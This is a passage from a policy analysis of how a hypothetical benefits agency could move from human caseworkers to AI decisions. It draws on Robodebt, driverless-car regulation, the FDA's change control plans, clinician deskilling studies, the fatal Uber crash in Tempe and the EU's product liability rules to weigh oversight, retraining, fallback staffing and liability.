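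Moving back a stage was fairly easy because passengers had other ways to travel. But the DMV did so only after someone was badly hurt, and it relied on Cruise for evidence about Cruise's own crash. The 2026 rules let the DMV cut a company's fleet, area or hours, or put a test driver back in the car, without closing the whole service. Officials are more likely to use a small penalty early than a drastic one. The rules also allow immediate suspension if a company misrepresents safety information. The invented agency could similarly give itself the power to return a single type of claim to staff, and it could keep the system's logs on its own servers so that it doesn't rely on the developer for evidence.

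### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt, a simple rule with no AI in it, from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported while receiving benefits, it treated the difference as undeclared earnings and calculated a debt.

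Suppose a student works full time for half the year and earns A$26,000. He then claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Income averaging would treat him as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. If that income disqualified him from the benefit, the scheme would demand that he repay A$7,800 he was entitled to. An expert witness to the later inquiry, writing in The Conversation, explained that averaging assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and people without standard full-time hours. These people also often need benefits for part of a year.

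Before Robodebt, officers treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate, and could ask an employer for payslips. Robodebt largely dropped that step and left recipients to show that the debt was wrong, which could be very hard. The scheme reached back to payments made in 2010–11, so some people needed payslips more than five years old, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA.

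The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each, and agreed in 2020 to settle with the victims for A$1.2 billion. Many of the debts were completely false, according to SBS.

Officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the Robodebt scheme was legal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the scheme continued even though tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases and oversight bodies held several inquiries. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, almost three years before the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income. The Federal Court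 ruled the method unlawful in 2019, and the government cancelled the affected debts the following year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its central finding, which Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, was that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that officials had shown remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the report sharply criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner, two of the bodies meant to protect the public.

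A caseworker with the student's payslips would have seen within minutes that he owed nothing. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen debts in the same way before sending any letters would have exposed the fault in the method. But Robodebt lasted four years because the people running it carried on despite the warnings. Caseworkers would have prevented many false debts, but the scheme also needed somebody with the power and the duty to stop it.

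Robodebt's victims had one advantage over the invented agency's claimants, because the rule was simple enough for a tribunal to see what was wrong with it. If an opaque system made the same kind of mistake, a tribunal could find one refusal wrong without discovering that thousands of others were wrong for the same reason.

### Visible and hidden errors

| | Driverless taxis | Robodebt | Invented agency under full replacement |
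|---|---|---|---|
| When errors come to light | Usually at once, when a car crashes or stops | Often only if the recipient finds old payslips | Seldom, unless the claimant appeals |
| Who has to prove the case | The company, before it gets a permit | The recipient, after the debt notice | The claimant, unless the agency arranges otherwise |
| How it starts | Tests with a safety driver | Real debts from the beginning | A silent trial, then an advisory pilot |
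| If the system stops | Passengers travel another way | The government recovers money more slowly | Claimants wait without income |

The agency has planned a careful start, but in other respects it is closer to Robodebt than to Waymo's taxis. Suppose half of its 4,000 yearly mistakes were wrong refusals, and one in five of the people affected appealed. Appeals would then reveal at most 400 wrong refusals, leaving at least 1,600 undetected. Waymo's critics can argue about its crash rate because police and a federal agency record crashes whether or not Waymo wants them to. To create a similar record of its own mistakes, the agency would have to pay a panel to re-decide claims that nobody has complained about.

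### The cost of waiting

Delaying a system that is already better than people also does harm. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, made the best-known version of this argument in 2017. They modelled road deaths if driverless cars were allowed once they were 10 per cent safer than the average driver, and if they were allowed only once they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, they concluded that the earlier start could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their finding that the earlier start saved more lives over the long term under every combination of conditions they explored, and over the short term under nearly all of them.

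In a simplified example, 35,000 people a year die on the roads and driverless cars do a tenth of the driving. If the cars are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, they save 350 lives a year, or 3,500 over ten years. If they are 90 per cent safer, they save 3,150 a year. Introducing the first cars ten years before the better ones therefore saves an extra 3,500 lives, as long as the early start does not delay the better cars.

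The argument is weaker if early failures set the technology back. In the same example, if a disaster led to a two-year ban just as the better cars were ready, the ban would result in 6,300 additional deaths, far more than the early start had prevented. It is hard to say how likely this is. Cruise's crash ended its driverless service, but Waymo kept its permit and expanded, so one company's failure does not always stop the others.

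Failures can also be correlated, so a fleet that has 10 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in most years could still do serious damage on the day of a bad software update. When a large power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road. Human drivers also make mistakes at dead traffic lights, but they don't all make the same one at once. Waymo has since updated its software, and California now requires companies to report whether several of their cars were immobilised together.

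It is also hard to tell whether a self-driving car is 10 per cent safer than a human driver. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a company would have to drive about 200 million miles for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement that small. That is nearly three-quarters of the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. An 80 per cent improvement would show up within two or three million miles. A regulator that set the bar at 10 per cent would therefore be relying mainly on simulations and the company's arguments when it first allowed the cars on the road, and could easily approve cars that were slightly worse than people. This is a minor worry for Waymo because its advantage is now so large, but it would be a serious one for a new competitor.

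The invented agency can't yet use the cost-of-waiting argument for full replacement. Its system makes as many mistakes as its staff, so waiting delays claimants' decisions but doesn't add mistakes, and conditional deployment would already speed up 60 per cent of claims. If the system's error rate on the harder claims fell to 10 per cent, the argument would be much stronger, because keeping staff on those claims would lead to 800 more mistakes each year. Even then, the agency would have to consider how it could reverse the change, because replacing dismissed caseworkers would take more than a week, whereas Waymo can take its cars off the road in an evening.

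### When replacement is justified

The system should first make fewer harmful mistakes than the best alternative the adopter could run, which may be better than its present process. For the invented agency, that alternative is conditional deployment, with 3,400 mistakes a year. The comparison should cover each kind of error separately, and also the groups most likely to have unusual cases, such as people with irregular earnings under Robodebt. Where the law requires a human decision, this evidence is not enough to justify replacement.

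People who get a wrong decision also need to be able to appeal to someone independent of the agency and the developer. The person hearing the appeal should decide the claim from scratch, without seeing the system's answer, and be able to ask a doctor for more evidence. Since the system cannot give reasons, the agency should have to show that the claimant does not qualify. If the system is stopping a benefit someone already receives, payments should continue until the appeal is over.

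Successful appeals should also affect other people's cases. Robodebt continued after tribunals rejected income averaging, because each ruling helped only the person who brought the case. The invented agency could adopt a rule that if three appeals in a month succeed for the same reason, the system stops deciding claims of that type until the panel has looked for similar cases. An official outside the team that benefits from the savings should have the power to enforce the rule. The agency would still need random audits to find mistakes that nobody appeals.

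Finally, the agency needs a tested fallback. If the system failed and it took three months to recruit and train new caseworkers, 12,500 claims would arrive in that time. Reserve staff able to handle a quarter of the old workload would decide 50 claims a day, leaving about 9,400 people waiting. The agency could pay the most urgent claimants provisionally, but it should arrange the money and legal authority in advance.

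Twice a year, the agency should switch the system off for a week to test whether the reserve staff can decide 50 claims a day, which a written plan would not show. It should count the claims they decide and have the panel check a sample. If the staff are too slow or make too many mistakes, the agency has no working fallback, and it should permanently return some claims to them so that they stay in practice.

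Full replacement is easiest to justify for narrow tasks in which mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct, such as recording a change of address. It can also be justified for dangerous tasks like driving, if the operator has strong evidence that people do worse and if outsiders can see the failures. The hypothetical agency can't yet justify it for all disability claims, because its system is worse than its staff on two in five claims and most wrongful refusals would never appear in the agency's records as mistakes.

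## Retraining the system and the staff

The invented agency's system is wrong on about 2 per cent of the claims it decides with confidence, but the panel measured this on one version of the software and one period's claims. Over a five-year contract, doctors will change how they write reports, parliament will change the rules and the developer will release new versions. Some staff will get out of practice at deciding claims alone, and new recruits may never have done it.

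### Why an error rate goes out of date

A system's error rate can rise even if nobody changes the software. Suppose again that the system gets 15 per cent of handwritten files wrong and about 1.3 per cent of the others, and that one in twenty of its claims is handwritten. If the handwritten share rose to three in twenty, the system's error rate would rise from 2 to about 3.4 per cent.

A new rule can immediately make some of a system's answers wrong. Suppose parliament relaxes the test for the benefit so that another 4 per cent of claimants qualify. A system trained on old decisions would go on refusing them, which means eight people a day if it decides every claim. Caseworkers can read a circular on Friday and apply it on Monday. The developer can't retrain the system that fast, because nobody has decided any claims under the new rule yet. If the system contains a language model, the developer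 could perhaps add the rule as a written instruction, but the agency wouldn't know how well that worked until the panel had checked the results.

The developer may also change the system without telling the agency, or the system may change without the developer knowing. Some products send each case to a general-purpose model run by another company, which may replace that model on its own schedule. The agency should therefore resubmit its few hundred old files every week, as it did during the silent trial, for as long as it uses the system.

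Results for one version are weak evidence about the next, even if both have the same error rate. Suppose the old and new versions each get 2 per cent of confident claims wrong, but only half of their errors are on the same claims. Each year, 300 people would then get a wrong decision where the old version would have been right, and they might all have the same illness. Caseworkers who had learned where the old version fails would not know to check for these new errors.

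### The FDA's change plans

The FDA faces the same problem with medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and this makes frequent retraining of its software slow. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again.

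The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and is not binding. It recommends a plan in three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, separately and combined

The previous edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains the same parts in detail. The description should cover only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It should also state how often the changes will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

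The protocol covers data, retraining, testing and release. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. The protocol lists the triggers for retraining, such as a set amount of new data or a noticeable drift in the cases, and sets the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The manufacturer may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

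The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the previous version. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could add up. Suppose the invented agency accepted any update whose error rate was no more than half a percentage point above its predecessor's, because no test can prove that two versions are exactly equal. Six updates that each passed this test could raise the error rate from 2 to 5 per cent.

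The FDA's hypothetical examples show when a plan no longer covers a change. The maker of an intensive-care alarm plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while catching almost as many emergencies, and is allowed to release the retrained version. But if that version can also predict emergencies before they begin, the maker must apply again before advertising this, because the plan had no test for it. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings carries out a planned change but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its plan, so it must also apply again. The invented agency would be in the same position if it replaced its panel with a single assessor.

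Selling a device with significant changes outside its plan is generally illegal, so manufacturers have a strong reason to follow the plan. However, the manufacturer runs the tests, and the FDA does not review each result before release. There is also little experience with these plans. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes research covering 2023 to 2025, which found that most makers of AI devices were not using them. The FDA evidently still supports these plans, since Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance on them for medical devices generally among the agency's priorities for 2026.

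### A change plan for the agency

The agency can write its own plan into the contract. Under this plan, the developer must keep the version fixed, including the version of any model it rents from another company, and give notice before changing anything. It must also keep the old version available for a year after each update. A named official outside the project approves the list of permitted changes, and the agency runs the tests itself.

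To test an update, the agency can run both versions on the latest 10,000 claims on which the old version was confident, or four months' worth. Suppose they disagree on 200. The panel needs to decide only those 200 to find out which version makes fewer mistakes. If the new version is right on 120 of them and the old one on 80, the new version's error rate is 0.4 percentage points lower, with a margin of 1.96 × √200 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.3 points either way. Two assessors read each claim, so this takes 400 readings. Re-deciding 1,000 of the new version's answers would take 2,000 readings and leave a margin of 0.9 points.

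The comparison is fair only if the developer did not train the new version on those claims. It also misses errors that both versions make. The agency therefore also needs a test set of perhaps 1,000 claims that the panel has already decided and the developer has never seen.

The test set is hard to keep hidden if the system runs on the developer's servers, because the developer receives every file the agency submits. The agency can help hide it by mixing the test claims in with ordinary ones and keeping the panel's answers to itself.

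The agency should also limit how often the developer can submit a version for testing. Suppose the developer submits ten versions that all have a true error rate of 2 per cent. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will typically have a measured error rate of about 1.3 per cent on 1,000 claims, just by luck. The agency should report only a pass or a fail, allow one or two attempts per update and regularly replace old test claims with new ones.

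| Change | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| A security fix that alters no answers on the old files | Releases it |
| Retraining on newer claims, as listed in the plan | Compares the versions, runs the hidden test, and releases the update if it passes |
| A new underlying model, or a new way of scoring confidence | Runs a new silent trial |
| A new kind of evidence or claim | Runs a silent trial, then an advisory pilot, for the affected claims |
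| A new law | Gives the affected claims to staff until the system passes a silent trial on them |
| A change that nobody announced | Restores the old version, or gives the claims to staff, until it knows what changed |

While a new version goes back to a silent trial, the old version can keep deciding claims, unless the law has changed or the update fixes a serious fault. Refusing all updates would be a mistake, because the agency would keep every fault the developer had already fixed.

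The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they will rerun old patient data on an updated model and tell patients about important differences. The agency could similarly rerun the past year's refused claims on its own updated model. A caseworker should then review any claim that the new version would grant.

### When the system learns from its own decisions

A developer that wants to retrain the system will ask for the agency's recent decisions, but the system has influenced those decisions. In the advisory pilot, the system was wrong on 20 of every 1,000 confident claims. Staff corrected 6 of those mistakes, accepted the other 14 and overrode 16 correct recommendations. If the developer treated the final decisions as the right answers, it would train the system to repeat 14 of its own mistakes and 16 of the staff's.

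The developer would not notice this from the totals. It would count 22 disagreements, an apparent error rate of 2.2 per cent, close to the true rate of 2 per cent. The match is a coincidence, because only 6 of the 22 are the system's mistakes.

Conditional deployment makes the problem worse. The system decides 30,000 claims a year and gets about 600 wrong, and all 600 would go back into the training data as correct answers. The system would score 100 per cent when measured against its own decisions. Retraining could also make it more confident in the same errors. More claims would then pass the confidence threshold, and staff would see fewer of the system's mistakes.

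Leaving the system's own decisions out of the training data doesn't solve this, because the developer would have only the harder claims that staff decide. If a new report form changed the straightforward claims, the data would not include the change. Appeals are no substitute, because they reveal hardly any claims that were wrongly granted.

When the standard for judging a device is imperfect, the FDA asks manufacturers whether the standard's errors are independent of the device's errors or tend to occur on the same cases. If the standard is the decisions of reviewers who have seen the device's output, the errors are not independent.

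The remedy is to have caseworkers decide a small random share of claims without seeing the system's output. The agency could send them 5 per cent of confident claims, or 1,500 a year. The system would process the same claims, and the panel would re-decide them without seeing either answer. The panel already checks that many claims, 125 a month, for the audit alarm, so this adds no work for it. The agency would get current error rates for both the system and unaided staff.

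The claims would take caseworkers 1,500 hours a year, at an hour each. Staff would also make about 30 more mistakes on them than the system would, but the panel would find nearly all of these and the agency could correct them.

The developer should train on the panel's answers rather than those of unaided staff, who get 4 per cent of these claims wrong, twice the system's rate. The agency also has to divide the claims at random between training and testing, since a system will usually do well on claims it was trained on. That leaves perhaps 750 new training examples a year, which may be too few to build a model, but the developer can give them extra weight when it updates one. An illness that affects one claimant in a hundred would appear only seven or eight times, so the agency should add more such claims and allow for this when it calculates overall rates.

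### The Polish endoscopists

All this relies on people who can still decide a claim without help. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports an American survey in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The fall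 was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for other factors did not remove it.

The fall is probably not due to chance, but the AI may not have caused it. Nobody randomised the patients, and they may have differed between the two periods. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, points out that doctors did about twice as many colonoscopies after the AI was introduced, so they may have paid less attention to each. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* gives a detection rate of 25.3 per cent with the AI switched on, also below the original 28.4. Either the doctors had become worse even with the AI's help, or something else had changed, such as the workload or the patients.

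Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said the team could not tell whether doctors saw less without the AI or had started to examine patients differently. The team also did not test whether the fall could be reversed.

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after AI is taken away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres because this did not require laboratory results.

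| Colonoscopies in which doctors found such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

This is reassuring but does not refute the Polish result. The interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. They also gained nothing from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

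The two studies also measured unaided work under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the invented agency's random share would make its staff look worse than they would be after a few months without the system. It would still fairly indicate how they would perform in the first weeks of a breakdown, when the agency would need them most.

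Robert Wachter, a physician quoted by Rosenbluth, notes that new technology has often made old skills obsolete without doing harm. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who published an editorial alongside the Polish study, argues that AI is different because it needs long-term human supervision as the world changes. His point applies strongly to the agency, whose staff decide the harder claims, take over when the system fails and supply the panel's members. If they lost their skill, the agency would lose its means of correcting the system.

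### What reviewers need to learn

During the silent trial, only the panel needs training. Its members should practise on the same claims and discuss their disagreements until they apply the rules the same way.

Before the advisory pilot, caseworkers need to see real examples of where the system failed in the trial. They also need to know what information it lacks, such as a relapse that a doctor would mention only on the phone. A reasonable rule for them is to override the system when they can point to a page in the file or an outside fact that contradicts its recommendation.

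The agency should test how caseworkers use the AI's advice, because the radiologists who passed a comprehension test still misused it. It can plant wrong recommendations to see whether caseworkers catch them, but it should also plant correct ones that look odd to see whether caseworkers reject them. Training that only warns people about automation bias could easily cause more mistakes than it prevents. In every 1,000 confident claims, 20 recommendations are wrong and 980 are correct. Suppose training reduced the share of wrong recommendations that staff accept from 70 to 50 per cent, which would prevent 4 mistakes. If staff also rejected just half a percentage point more of the correct recommendations, they would make about 5 new ones. To find out whether training reduces mistakes overall, the agency can train a random half of its caseworkers first and compare the two groups.

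Staff need new training after each material update to the system. The most useful examples are claims that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, because staff have learned to trust the system on claims like these. The panel will already have found them when it compared the versions.

New recruits should learn to decide claims before they see any advice. The evidence for this comes from another field, software development. Centrum.cz describes an experiment with 52 developers. Those who simply accepted the AI's code scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of understanding than those who worked without AI. Developers who asked the AI questions and requested explanations did better. An opaque system can't give the agency's recruits real explanations, so they have even more reason to start without it.

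Under conditional deployment, staff need practice with straightforward claims as well as hard ones, so that they can take the straightforward ones back from the system. If 30 caseworkers shared the 1,500 randomly selected claims each year, each would decide about one a week. The panel's checks would measure the group's annual error rate to within about one percentage point, which is precise enough to detect a rise from 4 to 6 per cent. Staff also need to rehearse the handover, including where to find the files and which claimants to deal with first.

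Under full replacement, reserve staff have to be able to decide every kind of claim without the system. The two weeks a year with the system switched off test whether they can, but don't give them enough practice. So they could also decide 5 per cent of all claims, or 2,500 a year, without seeing the system's output. The system's decision would still take effect unless the panel found it wrong.

### What retraining costs on each pathway

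The agency's staff now spend about 80,000 hours a year on claims, at one hour for a confident claim and two and a half for a harder one. The table uses the same times for the panel's readings and leaves out the panel's regular audits. For full replacement, the agency also compares versions on 2,500 of the harder claims, and the table uses an assumed disagreement rate of 10% between versions on those claims.

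| | Advisory mode | Conditional deployment | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident or other claims that people decide without the output, as a random share | 1,500 a year | 1,500 a year | 2,500 a year |
| Extra staff time for these | None, as staff decide them anyway | 1,500 hours a year | 4,000 hours a year |
| Panel time to compare two versions | 400 hours | 400 hours | 1,650 hours |
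| Main skill to maintain | Spotting wrong advice | Deciding hard claims and taking back easy ones | Deciding any claim without the system |

Advisory mode needs a new round of planted errors after each material update, so it may not be the cheapest option it appears to be. Each round adds 400 hours, with 200 readings by staff who see the advice and 200 by staff who do not. Full replacement needs the most practice time, but the agency could use the hours of reserve staff it must pay anyway.

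Conditional deployment frees about 30,000 hours a year. With one update a year, the random share and the version test take 1,900 of those hours, or about 6 per cent. With monthly updates, they would take 6,300, or 21 per cent, and staff would barely have time to learn one version's faults before the next arrived. The agency should therefore accept only one or two planned updates a year, plus urgent repairs, and put that limit in the contract.

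## Who answers for the decisions at each stage

Suppose the invented agency refuses a claimant with severe arthritis because its system misread a handwritten letter, and she goes four months without income. Someone has to explain the refusal to her, pay for the harm, and discipline anyone who deserves it. Someone also needs the power to stop the system before it misreads another letter. When a caseworker decides a claim alone, she can explain the decision, her manager can discipline her or move her to other work, and the agency pays. When a system takes part, these four duties can fall to different people or to nobody.

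### How responsibility moves

A silent trial changes nothing for claimants, because staff still make every decision without the output. After that, the answers shift at each stage.

| | Advisory mode | Conditional deployment | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains a decision | The caseworker who made it | A caseworker who decides the claim again | Reserve staff or the appeal body |
| Who can be disciplined | The caseworker for a careless review, or her manager for allowing too little time | The officials who set the limits and ran the audits | The officials who approved the replacement and kept it running |
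| Who pays for harm | Mainly the agency | The agency, with a larger share for the developer if the contract or the law provides for it | The same, with more at stake for both |
| Who can stop the system | The official who owns the project | The owner, and the audit alarm automatically | The owner, and an official outside the team |

In advisory mode, a caseworker can answer for a decision only if she made it herself. If she accepted the recommendation without reading the file, any explanation she gives is a guess about what the system did.

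Under conditional deployment, no caseworker has read the claim. To explain a refusal, the agency can have a caseworker decide the claim from scratch. If she also refuses it, she can give reasons that the claimant can dispute, and if she approves it, the agency should pay the benefit. If half of the system's 30,000 decisions a year were refusals and one in five of those claimants asked for reasons, these reviews would take 3,000 hours a year, a tenth of the time the system saves. The caseworker's reasons would justify the refusal but would not show how the system reached it, and EU law may require the agency to explain that too.

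The developer's mistakes also pass through fewer people before they reach claimants. The agency can't discipline a company as it would an employee, but it can withhold payment or end the contract, and in some industries a regulator can withdraw a permit.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the person nearest the failure can be blamed even if she had little control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls such a person a moral crumple zone. She absorbs the blame and so protects the system's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

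One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

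The Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, is a counterexample. Its screen indicated to the technician that it had not delivered a dose when it had, and the manufacturer got the blame. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had already traced the fault. Elish concludes that a moral crumple zone is most likely to form right after a publicised accident, before anyone understands the technology's part in it. She picked her cases by hand, so they show that this happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

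### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then at different moments as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, so any emergency response then depended on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez.

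Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the crash and did not look up until about one second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her more slowly.

Uber had removed several safeguards against a distracted driver. It switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving. In autumn 2017 it stopped putting a second employee in each car, which let it test more cars. A camera filmed the drivers, but managers seldom watched the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode and earned a performance reward a few months earlier.

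Uber could have done better at the time. When it resumed testing that December, it put a second employee back in the car, left the Volvo's automatic braking on and monitored drivers' attention in real time. Uber claimed that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages over the accident.

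The criminal case followed the pattern Elish had described. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, the prosecutor told the court Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that with only one employee in the car, a crash had been a matter of time.

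Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. She broke a clear rule against using a phone, and unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she could have seen the danger by looking up. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that nearly always works, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of such work. Her conviction is easier to defend than the decision to prosecute nobody else. Eight days after the death, the governor withdrew Uber's permission to test in Arizona, but the state had never required Uber to show how it would keep its drivers attentive.

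The invented agency could put its reviewers in the same position. Its caseworkers accepted 70 per cent of the planted errors, so disciplining everyone who accepted a wrong refusal would punish most of them for behaviour the agency had already measured. A fairer test is whether most colleagues would have caught the mistake with the same file, screen and time. A caseworker who never opened the medical evidence may still deserve discipline, and so may a manager whose targets left the caseworker no time to open it.

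### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this liability to software, for products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. With an opaque system she might never manage this, so the directive helps her in two ways:

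- **Disclosure.** If her claim is plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court may require the manufacturer to present it in an understandable form.
- **Presumptions.** If the manufacturer withholds that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, she has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

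The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a system in an EU hospital discharges a patient who has skin cancer. She could demand the test results for the version that assessed her. But a system that catches 97 per cent of cancers misses three in a hundred even when it works as designed, so one missed cancer does not prove a defect. She would have to show that the system was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Her best evidence would be a large enough set of audited cases.

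Other provisions stop the developer from shifting the cost. It can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose later, if the defect came from its own update or its failure to supply one needed for safety. It can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, as Doctronic tried to do in its Utah terms. It also gains less by blaming a reviewer, because it owes the injured person full compensation even if someone else also made a mistake, such as a doctor who reviewed the system's answer and missed the error. National law may, however, let the developer recover some of the money from the hospital.

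An adopter such as a private clinic may become liable as a manufacturer if it builds its own system or substantially modifies an existing one outside the developer's control. This is a good reason to be careful about retraining a purchased system on local data without the developer's agreement.

The directive would do little for the arthritis claimant. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it does not cover money lost through an AI agent's mistakes, and four months of missing benefit is a loss of that kind. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so she might have a claim if the refusal made her clinically depressed, but she would first have to persuade a court that a wrong answer about eligibility makes software unsafe. Otherwise, she would have to recover the arrears through her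 appeal and seek anything more under national law, or under the GDPR if the agency had breached it.

A separate AI Liability Directive might have closed part of this gap, but the European Commission withdrew its proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist groups in the European Parliament were divided over it by late October. Italy acted on its own, and according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer.

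The product liability rules will also take effect unevenly, because each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished and reports no significant progress in 13 countries. It leaves out Germany, which published its act on 27 October. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private developer.

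Germany has gone further on disclosure. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order suppliers and others who are not being sued to hand over evidence. A German hospital should therefore expect to produce its logs when a patient sues the developer.

The old rules still apply to products on the market before the deadline, so a buyer should ask when the developer first released the system. The United Kingdom has not yet changed its law. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Law Commission on 8 October opened a consultation on treating software and AI systems as products and expects to report in late 2027.

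### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

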